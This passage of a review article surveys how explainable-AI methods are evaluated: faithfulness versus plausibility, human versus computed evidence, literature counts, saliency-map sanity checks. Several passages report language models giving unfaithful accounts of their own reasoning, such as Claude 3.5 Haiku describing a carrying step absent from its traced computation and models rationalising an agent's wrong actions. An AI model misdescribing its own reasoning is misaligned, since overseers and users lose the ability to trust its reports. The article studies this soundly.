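# Algorithmic metrics and human evidence for claims that an AI method is explainable

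## What a claim of explainability says and what counts as evidence for it

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of machine learning research that tries to make AI models understandable to people. A modern model may consist of billions of numbers set by automatic training, and nobody can tell from reading them why the model turned down a loan application or flagged a scan. Researchers therefore build explanation methods, which are procedures that give people an account of why a model gave an output or how it works. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour "in human-understandable terms". Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, similarly define interpretability as the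 ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. Most of the literature uses "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably, though some authors keep "interpretable" for models simple enough to read directly.

A paper that calls its method explainable claims that the method's explanations let some group of people understand a model or do something with it. Papers usually support this claim with a table of scores and a few sample explanations. How far this evidence supports the claim depends on the kind of explanation the method produces and on exactly what the paper asserts about it.

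### Four kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its importance to the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrate it with a model that predicts flu: sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Their method, LIME, gets such numbers by experiment. It makes many altered copies of the input with some parts removed, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies nearest the original counting most. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

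L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where L measures how badly g imitates the real model f in the neighbourhood π of this input, and Ω measures how complicated g is, for instance by counting its non-zero weights. The first term concerns the model. The second is a proxy, a cheap measure in place of the outcome of interest: a short list is presumably easier to take in than a long one, but LIME computes Ω without anyone reading the list. When the input is an image, researchers often draw the attribution over the picture, and the result is a saliency map.

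A counterfactual explanation shows a changed input for which the model would have produced a different output. In the standard illustration, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells her that she would have received it with an income of £45,000. She learns one change that would have led to approval, but nothing about how the model works internally.

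Other explanations describe what happens inside the model. Researchers at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on their language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that one feature became active when the input mentioned or showed the Golden Gate Bridge, and that turning the feature up made the model's replies focus on the bridge. The explanation is the feature's label, "the Golden Gate Bridge". A critic objected in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that the label fits only when the feature is strongly active, and that most of the time it is active, the text is unrelated to the bridge.

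Language models can also explain themselves on request. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It answered 95 and, when asked how, described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers found a different process inside the model, where one path estimated the rough size of the sum while a parallel path worked out the last digit.

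### Three claims in one word

"This method is explainable" can mean that the method's explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model does. It can also mean that a named group, such as loan applicants or radiologists, correctly understands what the explanation implies about the model. Or it can mean that the explanation helps that group with a named task, such as catching the model's mistakes. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

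A printout of every weight in a linear model with thousands of inputs is a perfectly faithful explanation, because the weights are the model. But Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no user can reasonably be expected to understand a prediction that depends on hundreds or thousands of features, even if they can inspect every weight. The printout also doesn't help a doctor who has only the time between two appointments to read it.

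Short explanations can fail in the same way, and less visibly. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she raise her balance to $14,000. She decides to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being two years older would make no difference. The bank's counterfactual explanation is correct, but she misreads it, because it covers only a balance of exactly $14,000 with her other details unchanged. Both assumptions can be wrong if the bank uses a model with a jagged decision boundary, such as a random forest (a common model that combines many decision trees), and she cannot tell from the explanation whether it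 uses one. Günther and colleagues want lenders to issue such explanations with a card stating which other changes would invalidate the advice.

A model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 is the opposite case, because it is easy to understand but false. The model said it carried the 1, but that step does not appear in the computation Anthropic traced. The explanation is also a poor guide to the model's errors, since it would lead a user to look for mistakes in the carrying.

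An explanation can also help users without showing how the system works or being understood. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that colours the words supposedly behind its answer. It colours random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find the coloured content words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more and make better decisions. Yet the colours have no connection with how the system reached its answer, and a user could benefit from them without knowing what they stand for.

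An explanation can be faithful to the model and understood by its user without being helpful. For example, a counterfactual may follow the model's decision boundary exactly but require a loan applicant to change her age or race (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). She understands the explanation but can't use it to get a loan. It might still be very useful in a discrimination complaint, so a claim of helpfulness has to specify the task.

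Researchers disagree about whether an unfaithful explanation is worth having if it helps the user. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but concede that a faithful one may be too technical to use. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow an exception for a user who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. Jacovi and Goldberg's colouring fits that exception, but it helps only as long as neat colouring happens to coincide with right answers, and the user gets no warning when that stops. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, argue that a correct explanation is wasted effort if users do not understand it, while an effective but incorrect one can do harm. They do accept explanations that are true enough for their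 purpose, like an underground map that leaves out scale and orientation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that many authors confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst outcome, since the judge has no reason to look further. A developer can easily produce such explanations by training a text generator on explanations that people wrote. The generator will write convincing prose that may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

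Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation is faithful does not show whether it is, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human judgements of an explanation's quality therefore measure its plausibility, however the experimenter words the question.

Implausible explanations can also mislead a reader. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on posts held back from training. For one post, LIME attributed the prediction partly to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The attribution looks absurd, but it very likely reflected what the model was doing, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. An odd-looking explanation may come from a bad model or a bad explanation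 method, and Nauta and colleagues stress that readers cannot tell which by visual inspection.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will not match the model's behavior on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask researchers to establish when a method is faithful enough rather than look for a single counterexample. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied this graded approach to self-explanations from 18 language models. They had other models predict each model's answer to a case from its answer to a closely related one, with and without its explanation of that answer. The explanations closed between 11 and 37% of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without them and perfect accuracy. Between 5 and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model explained, led every predictor to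 the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

These results bear on a dispute about whether self-explanations can be faithful at all. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt it because a language model writes its explanation by the same process that produced the answer and has no access to what went on inside. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations aided prediction more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. That finding is hard to reconcile with the model having no access at all, though its explanations are still far from something a judge could rely on.

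### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of testing explanations by how much they involve people, and most later work uses their scheme.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing real tasks. If a developer claims that explanations help doctors diagnose a disease, the experimenter compares the errors doctors make with and without the explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations written by humans for the same task. These studies are slow and expensive, but they measure the benefit the developer claimed.

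Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people, usually lay participants, on simplified tasks. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, which records their opinions. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they say what change to the input would produce a different output. Both simulation tasks measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model. Experimenters should measure it with and without the explanation to learn what the explanation added.

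Functionally grounded evaluation uses computed scores and involves no people. The researcher picks a formal proxy for quality, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of features in an explanation, and computes it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this suitable when earlier experiments with people have validated the type of model or the proxy, when a method is still immature, or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

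Passing a test at the top level does not imply passing those at the lower levels. The invented colouring scheme would pass an application-grounded test, because its users do make better decisions, but it should fail any test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg accordingly rule out user performance as evidence of faithfulness. Faithfulness has to be tested on the model itself, usually without people. Understanding and help are claims about people, so a functionally grounded score is evidence for them only under an assumption that somebody has to have checked.

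### The signal and the receiver

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, argue for testing explanations on people by analogy with communication. Almost all the papers they reviewed that had no human testing reported algorithmic performance, and some also included a few example explanations. Suh and colleagues call this "circumstantial evidence" and judge it insufficient when a paper's central claim is that its method is explainable. They argue that an explanation is a signal, and that however much the sender refines it, only the receiver can confirm that it arrived and that she understood it correctly. Without that confirmation, they argue, nothing distinguishes "explainable" AI from any other AI.

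Suh and colleagues consider two replies that authors make to this. Some authors treat their explanations as obviously clear because they are brief or in plain language, but a brief text in one's own language can be baffling. Others built their method with the help of experts in the field. Suh and colleagues grant that this makes a meaningful signal more likely, but experts can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand methods they helped to design. Suh and colleagues exempt work in which scientists use explanations to discover a principle of nature and then publish it. Other specialists can check the principle directly, so a broader test of comprehension is probably unnecessary.

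Sokol and Vogt also regard explainability as a process of communication rather than a property of the thing communicated, but they draw a more lenient conclusion. They argue that someone who proposes a new algorithm for a familiar type of explanation, such as counterfactuals, should have to validate only the algorithm, because earlier studies have already tested that type on people. This would spare researchers many redundant experiments. The loan applicant's case is a reason to hesitate. She received a counterfactual and misread it because of the shape of one bank's decision boundary, which no earlier study of counterfactuals in general could have covered.

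The signal argument also has a limit, which is that a receiver can confirm that she understood a message but not that it was true. Even her word that she understood is weak evidence. Sokol and Vogt note that an explanation can persuade people that they understand a system when they do not, and that even a placebo explanation, which contains no useful information, can create trust. To confirm understanding in the sense that Suh and colleagues need, the receiver must get something right that she would otherwise have got wrong.

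### How much circumstantial evidence is worth

Probability theory gives "circumstantial" an exact meaning. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more probable if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says how to use it:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a paper claims that an explanation method lets nurses predict a model's output, and a reader is 50% confident that the claim is true. The paper shows attractive examples. If the claim is true, the probability of seeing such examples might be 0.95. If it is false, the probability might still be 0.80, because a method can produce good-looking explanations that teach people nothing, and the authors choose which ones to print. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, so the examples raise the reader's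 confidence from 50% to about 54%.

Suppose the authors instead run an experiment with nurses. It has 80% power, so it detects a real effect four times in five, and a false-positive rate of 5%. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 and raises the same reader's probability for the claim to about 94%. All the probabilities here are invented for illustration; nobody has measured them for XAI papers. The table also includes a reader who starts out sceptical and a careless version of the experiment.

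| Evidence (invented numbers) | Probability if claim true | Probability if claim false | Likelihood ratio | Confidence from 50% | Confidence from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive examples | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 54% | 12% |
| Positive result, sound test | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 94% | 64% |
| Positive result, careless test | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 80% | 31% |

On these numbers, it would take about sixteen independent pieces of evidence as weak as the examples to match one sound test. Examples in a paper are not independent, because the same authors picked them all, so adding more helps less than this calculation implies. The same reasoning applies to computed scores. A good score is weaker evidence the more often methods that fail with nurses also achieve it.

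A likelihood ratio also applies to only one claim. The nurses' result might have a ratio of 16 for the claim that they can predict the model, a smaller one for the claim that they will make fewer medication errors, and a ratio close to 1 for the claim that the method is faithful on inputs the experiment didn't include. The ratio of 16 depends on a false positive rate of 5%. If the experimenters measure ten outcomes and report only the one that came out well, or give the explanation group more practice than the comparison group, false positives become more common. At a rate of 20%, the ratio falls to 4.

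## How often papers test their explanations on people

Most papers on explainable AI do not test their explanations on people. Estimates of the share with such tests range from under 1% to over 20%, depending on which papers the reviewers counted and how they looked for the tests.

### 128 papers out of 18,254

The lowest estimate comes from Suh and colleagues, who spent three months with a professional librarian designing two searches of Scopus, a large database of academic publications and preprints. The broad search found 18,254 papers whose title or abstract contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". It excluded review articles, workshop papers and anything not in English. The narrow search kept only the 253 papers whose title or abstract also had a word for people ("human", "user", "end-user") closely followed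 by a word for testing ("experiment", "trial", "evaluation", "feedback", "interview" and a few others).

The team then read these 253 papers and set aside 16 as off topic, mostly reviews of the field and philosophical arguments. Three people checked each of the other 237 for any experiment with people that tested the proposed method, and settled disagreements together. They found that 128 papers included such an experiment and 109 did not. Those 128 are 0.7% of the 18,254 papers. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that she had expected 40%, or perhaps 30%.

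Papers scored zero for several reasons. Some authors declared that their method was explainable by design and so needed no experiment. Others proposed a framework or a way of evaluating explanations but never tried it on anyone. A third group trained the model on people's data, or compared the explanations with labels that annotators had already written, but tested no one. The comparison with labels comes closest to qualifying because it involves human judgement, but it measures plausibility, not whether a reader understood the model better. Any experiment on people earned a score of 1, including some that only asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

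Suh and colleagues took the scoring rule from Miller, Howe and Sonenberg's *Explainable AI* (2017), which argues that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves instead of for users. To support this, Miller and colleagues quickly scanned 23 articles on the reading list of a 2017 workshop. They dropped one article, judged five others off topic, and found three more that had no method to evaluate. Of the remaining 14, four based their evaluation on data from human behavioural studies. Suh and colleagues misreport this scan, describing the articles as papers published at the workshop and stating that none of the 23 included any empirical testing. The correct figure is 4 in 14, or 29%, from a tiny sample that Miller and colleagues called "merely illustrative".

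### How far off the 0.7% could be

Suh and colleagues read 253 papers and counted the other 18,001 as having no human evaluation because their titles and abstracts contained none of the word pairs used in the search. Authors often leave an experiment out of the abstract, especially when it is a small part of the paper. The word list also omits "study", so an abstract that mentions "a user study with 60 nurses" would not match unless it contained another listed pair. "We evaluated the explanations with users" would not match either, because the search required the word for people to come first.

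Other reviews suggest that the search missed many papers. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports more than a hundred papers matching keywords for both explainable AI and user studies at nine conferences over five years. Nauta and colleagues found user studies in 22% of 312 papers from twelve conferences, or about 69 papers. Those twelve conferences are unlikely to have produced more than half as many human evaluations as the whole of Scopus. The collections don't overlap perfectly, so none of these comparisons gives a corrected percentage.

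The denominator is also doubtful, because the broad search would catch a policy paper calling for "transparent AI" as readily as a paper proposing an explanation method. Suh and colleagues tried to allow for this by assuming that the whole collection had the same share of off-topic papers as the 253 they read, about 6%, which leaves the result at roughly 0.7%. The true share may well be higher. In a similar search of Scopus, *What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023) discarded 94 of the 281 papers read in full, because they were surveys, frameworks or tutorials, or used no explanation method. But even if a third of the 18,254 papers were irrelevant, 128 would still be only 1.05% of the rest, so the irrelevant papers affect the estimate far less than the missed experiments do.

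Suh and colleagues argue that even if their search were off by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods on people. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that fixing the search would make the problem disappear, though a figure of 7% would contradict the "Fewer Than 1%" in the paper's title. Reading a random sample of 300 of the unread papers would be a quick way to check. The sample should contain about 19 human evaluations if the true figure is 7%, and none if it is 0.7%.

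The same gap undermines their claim that, among papers that do not explicitly mention humans, fewer than eight in 1,000 validate their explanations with people. All 128 validated papers came from the group that did mention human testing, and the team read none of the others. Their result for the 237 papers they scored is better supported. Of these, 46% had no human evaluation, even though all 237 had a phrase like "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract.

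### Counts at AI conferences

Nauta and colleagues searched twelve major AI conferences from 2014 to 2020 for titles containing words like "explain" or "interpret", and kept the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 33% offered only example outputs as evidence, 58% included some quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study. At least 13% must have had both a quantitative evaluation and a user study. Only 23% of the user studies involved domain experts, so about one paper in twenty tested its method on them. The reviewers did not read appendices, so they may have missed a few experiments.

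Over those years the share of papers relying on examples alone fell and the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Nauta and colleagues conclude that evaluation was maturing, but this was mainly true of evaluation that needs no participants. Even there, most papers measured only one or two of the twelve properties of a good explanation that the reviewers had listed. Papers that measured just one often chose coherence, meaning agreement with what people already know or believe. Coherence measures plausibility, so a good part of the 58% has no bearing on faithfulness.

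Moshkovitz and colleagues covered more recent work at three machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They say their 617 papers come from 2023 and 2024, although their results table also has a column for ICLR 2025. Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed a user study with real people. Another 4% claimed to have simulated a user study without participants.

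A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 papers. To check it, the researchers drew 25 pairs of a paper and a question at random and answered those themselves. Their answers matched the model's on 22 of them (88%). With so few checks, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be between about 70% and 96%. The checks also averaged barely one per question, so they give almost no information about the user-study question in particular. This matters when most of the right answers are "no". If the model had wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of the papers without a user study, it would have reported a rate of about 12% even if no paper had one. An error that large is unlikely on such a plain question, and the rate was steady across conferences, between 9 and 11%, though it would also be steady if the model made the same error at every conference. The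 56% is less reliable for another reason, which is that the model recorded what the papers claimed, and Moshkovitz and colleagues say explicitly that they did not use it to judge whether the tests were sound.

### Cancer imaging

Medical researchers who validate their explanations rely more on people than on metrics. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024 that applied explainable AI to scans such as mammograms, CT and MRI. Of these, 178 (48%) reported no validation of the explanations. Of the 193 studies that did, 104 relied on the judgement of experts or users, 74 combined several approaches, 10 used quantitative metrics and 8 compared the explanations with established clinical knowledge, with a few studies counted in more than one group. The combined approaches usually included expert feedback, so close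 to half of all 371 studies may have consulted a clinician in some way.

That is a much higher rate of human involvement than at the machine learning conferences, probably in part because these projects often already have radiologists on the team. But the experts mostly judged whether an explanation agreed with their own diagnostic reasoning, which again tests plausibility. Fotopoulos and colleagues note that researchers generally collected this feedback without testing more rigorously whether the explanations were faithful. The few quantitative studies were hardly better, because most of their metrics, such as the area under the curve (a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups), evaluated the model's predictions rather than its explanations.

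Validation also varied by type of scan. About three quarters of the mammography and ultrasound studies reported some validation, compared with fewer than half of the studies using CT or MRI.

### Why the figures differ

| Review | Papers counted | Evidence from people | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 articles from a 2017 reading list | 29% | not counted |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 method papers, 2014–2020 | 22% | 58% quantitative, 33% examples only |
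| Mainali and Weber | 187 application papers, 2016–2022 | not counted separately | 19% had an evaluation of any kind |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers in Scopus | 0.7% (54% of the 237 scored) | not counted |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 conference papers, mostly 2023–2024 | 11% | 56% claim faithfulness tests |
| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 371 cancer-imaging studies, 2017–2024 | 28% expert or user checks only, 20% mixed | 3% quantitative metrics |

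Much of the spread comes from differences in the kind of paper surveyed. Researchers who introduce a new explanation method at a competitive conference have to persuade reviewers that it is better than the old ones, while those who add an off-the-shelf explanation to a crop-yield model do not. Mainali and Weber studied applied papers of this second kind, which use an existing explanation method and call the result explainable. They found that 81% of 187 such papers did not evaluate the explanations at all, even though a case study or a computed score would have counted. Of the 102 papers that simply used the software library for SHAP, a popular feature-attribution method, 92 had no evaluation. Such papers are much more common in Scopus than at the top conferences, so Suh and colleagues should have found a lower rate than Nauta and colleagues even with a perfect search.

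The choice of conferences also affects the rate. The share of papers with user studies seems to have halved, from 22% in 2014–2020 to 11% in 2023–2024, but Nauta and colleagues' earlier count included conferences on computer vision, language processing and data mining that are missing from the later one. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to smaller samples of 2025 papers, they got 19% for CVPR, a computer vision conference, and 20% for ACL, a language-processing conference. The rate may therefore not have fallen, but there is no sign that it has risen either, despite years of papers calling for more human evaluation. Suh and colleagues found that 11 of their 253 papers cited Miller and colleagues' call for testing on people, and only six of those 11 had done such testing.

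More than half the papers in each of these reviews had no evidence from people, even under the broadest definitions of such evidence. At the AI conferences, computed tests were two and a half to five times as common as user studies.

The reviewers did not compare each paper's evidence with its claims, so their findings don't show what share of papers make unsupported claims. A paper that claims only faithfulness needs no participants. Miller and colleagues did not want every paper to include a human experiment, and accepted tests without people, especially for methods at an early stage. About 19% of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted were mainly about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations, and much of that work is meant for other researchers. A missing user study is a fault when authors say or imply that their explanations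 help doctors, loan applicants or other users, and nobody has counted how many papers do this.

### What practitioners do

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Most were academics, and only about 18% worked in industry. Asked how they had evaluated whether the explanations were correct, with more than one answer allowed, they replied as follows:

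| How they checked the explanations | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 44% |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 38% |
| Used a quantitative metric | 35% |
| Ran a user study | 12% |
| Did not check, but the explanations matched their expectations | 15% |
| Did not check, and were unsure whether they were correct | 9% |

The survey had only 34 respondents, so the 12% who ran user studies are four people. Still, the most common check was again to compare explanations with what experts already believed. Five respondents trusted explanations because they matched expectations, which is an informal version of the same check. A method that reliably produced plausible but unfaithful explanations would pass both checks.

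Among the respondents, 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. This tied for the most common difficulty with understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Their main reasons for choosing a method were that it was easy to implement (53%) or popular (47%), while 29% cited rigorous research and testing. Yet 76% said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who liked explanation methods may have been more likely to answer the survey, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

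## What a few example explanations can show

Example outputs are the only evidence in many papers on explanation methods. They show the reader the format of an explanation, such as coloured pixels or a ranked list of words, and prove that the method can produce one at least once. They can suggest a hypothesis. They can also reveal an obvious failure, as LIME's list of "Posting", "Host" and "Re" did for the newsgroup classifier.

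Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, accept that understanding starts with intuition and that examples build it. They object when researchers stop there, because an argument from examples assumes that the printed examples are typical and that the method reflects the model. Papers too often leave these assumptions unchecked.

### Choosing what to print

Readers rarely learn how many explanations an author looked at before choosing which to print. Suppose that 30% of a method's explanations look good, and that an author inspects 20 of them to find four for a figure. The chance that at least four of the 20 look good is

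1 − Σ C(20, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(20−k), summed over k = 0 to 3, which is 1 − 0.107 = 0.893.

She can find four good-looking explanations for her figure about nine times in ten, and she almost certainly will if she inspects 40. If she picked four at random, all four would look good less than 1% of the time.

| Share of explanations that look good | Chance of at least four good among 20 | Chance of at least four good among 40 | Chance that four random ones are all good |
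|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 58% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 89% | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 66% |

Four good examples therefore favour a method that works 90% of the time over one that works 30% of the time by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 if they were picked from 20, compared with about 81 if they were drawn at random. The printed figure could look the same in both cases, so its value as evidence depends on how the examples were chosen, which the reader usually can't see.

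Sometimes even a paper's authors can't establish how its examples were chosen. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) reports that language models asked to explain an agent's wrong actions often rationalised them, in 16 of 20 cases. The paper concedes that its logs do not record the selection of those cases in enough detail to rule out cherry-picking, and that this puts the headline number in doubt.

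An author can also cherry-pick among several explanations of a single decision. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call a counterfactual cherry-picked if another one ranks higher by the criterion the provider actually uses. In their example, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The lender prefers explanations that change the fewest features, and the best one by that criterion is that she would have got the loan if she earned €28,000 and were a man. To hide the role of gender, the lender can switch afterwards to a criterion based on overall distance. The best explanation is then that she would have got the loan with an income of €26,000, a permanent job and an age of 31. Both criteria are standard, so an auditor who hears only about the second has no grounds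 to object. Hinns and colleagues found that cherry-picking can be hard to detect even with full access to the procedure, and they recommend constraining the procedure in advance instead of relying on detection.

### The same picture from an untrained model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested the assumption that a saliency map reflects the model. They noticed that some popular maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model or training data, so it cannot explain a prediction, even if its picture looks sensible.

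Their first test destroys what the model has learned. They took a trained image classifier, replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and drew the map again. They then did the same with each layer below it until they had randomised the whole network. For Inception v3, a large network trained on photographs, this took 17 steps. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact, and repeated the experiments on smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothes.

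In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network on them to over 95% accuracy. This network has memorised the wrong labels and can only guess on new images. They argue that if an explanation stays the same after a network is retrained on CT scans with randomly reassigned diagnoses, it explained nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

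The plain gradient, which measures how much the model's output changes when a pixel changes slightly, passed both tests. GradCAM, which draws a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, also passed both. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly unchanged maps no matter how many layers were randomized. Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM, did too. With shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation's maps changed but still marked most of a digit as evidence for the prediction.

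Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the signs of the pixel scores, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the prediction, lost any relation to the original signs almost at once.

The picture can survive because some of it never came from the model. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's value by a number obtained from the network. Even if those numbers are pure noise, black pixels stay at zero and bright ones stand out, so the result still looks like the photograph. Edges also survive because a convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the image. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with a single 3×3 filter and showed that the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the filter's nearby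 outputs are active. That pattern of activity is the same throughout a uniform region but changes at an edge, so the gradient changes there too, and the edge appears on the map whether or not the network has learned anything.

### Disputes about the randomisation tests

In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to invent, against an earlier version of this work. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black, and when the starting image is also black, the method scores all of them exactly zero for any network. Those shared zeros inflate the rank correlation used to compare maps. Two random lists of positive numbers correlate at more than 0.8 if half their entries are shared zeros. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and random networks fell to about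 0.4, and when they kept all the pixels but restored the signs, it fell to zero. They conceded that people look at the picture and not the numbers, and that nobody had adequately studied how viewers interpret the difference. Their defence therefore doesn't support a paper that prints unsigned maps.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of images. When an image contains a single digit on a black background, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, and a good method should highlight it for both. They built tasks in which the correct explanations for the two networks differ. In one, each input was two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained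 one. This shows that the method can respond to what a model has learned, though the paper's evidence is itself mostly example maps.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two faults in using the weight test to rank methods. A map of pure noise scores very well because it never resembles the earlier map. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact, so a faithful map should still mark anything those lower layers ignore as unimportant. In networks with connections that skip layers, randomising one layer may hardly change the output. In tests that blur the regions a map marks as important, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient methods that do better under randomisation. Binder and colleagues would keep randomisation as a yes-or-no check. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024)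 proposes two repaired versions, one that averages out noise and one that avoids the biased similarity measures.

None of these critics defends a map that is independent of the model. A map that stays the same when the whole network is random, on a task where the right answer should change, does not explain the network. Passing the tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, calls the two tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for a real task.

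Researchers still use the weight test in this limited way. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomised every weight and redrew its maps for 100 photographs, because the maps could resemble the output of an edge detector. The correlation between old and new maps was 0.28, and the regions they selected overlapped by only 4%. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a much worse result for SplitLRP, whose maps had a similarity of 0.99 or higher to the originals after the last three layers were randomised. By Binder and colleagues' argument, some of that similarity is legitimate, because the earlier layers were unchanged.

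### When the reader supplies the meaning

Researchers who study a model's internal parts often show the inputs that activate a part most strongly and let the reader infer what that part detects. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that made it largest.

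The top sentences for neuron 221 differed between datasets, even though the model was the same. Those from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Those from a Wikipedia dataset began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Someone shown only the Quora sentences would probably conclude that the neuron detects song titles.

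To see how common this was, the researchers picked neurons at random, and two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences. A set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of the 768 numbers), or sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

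| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
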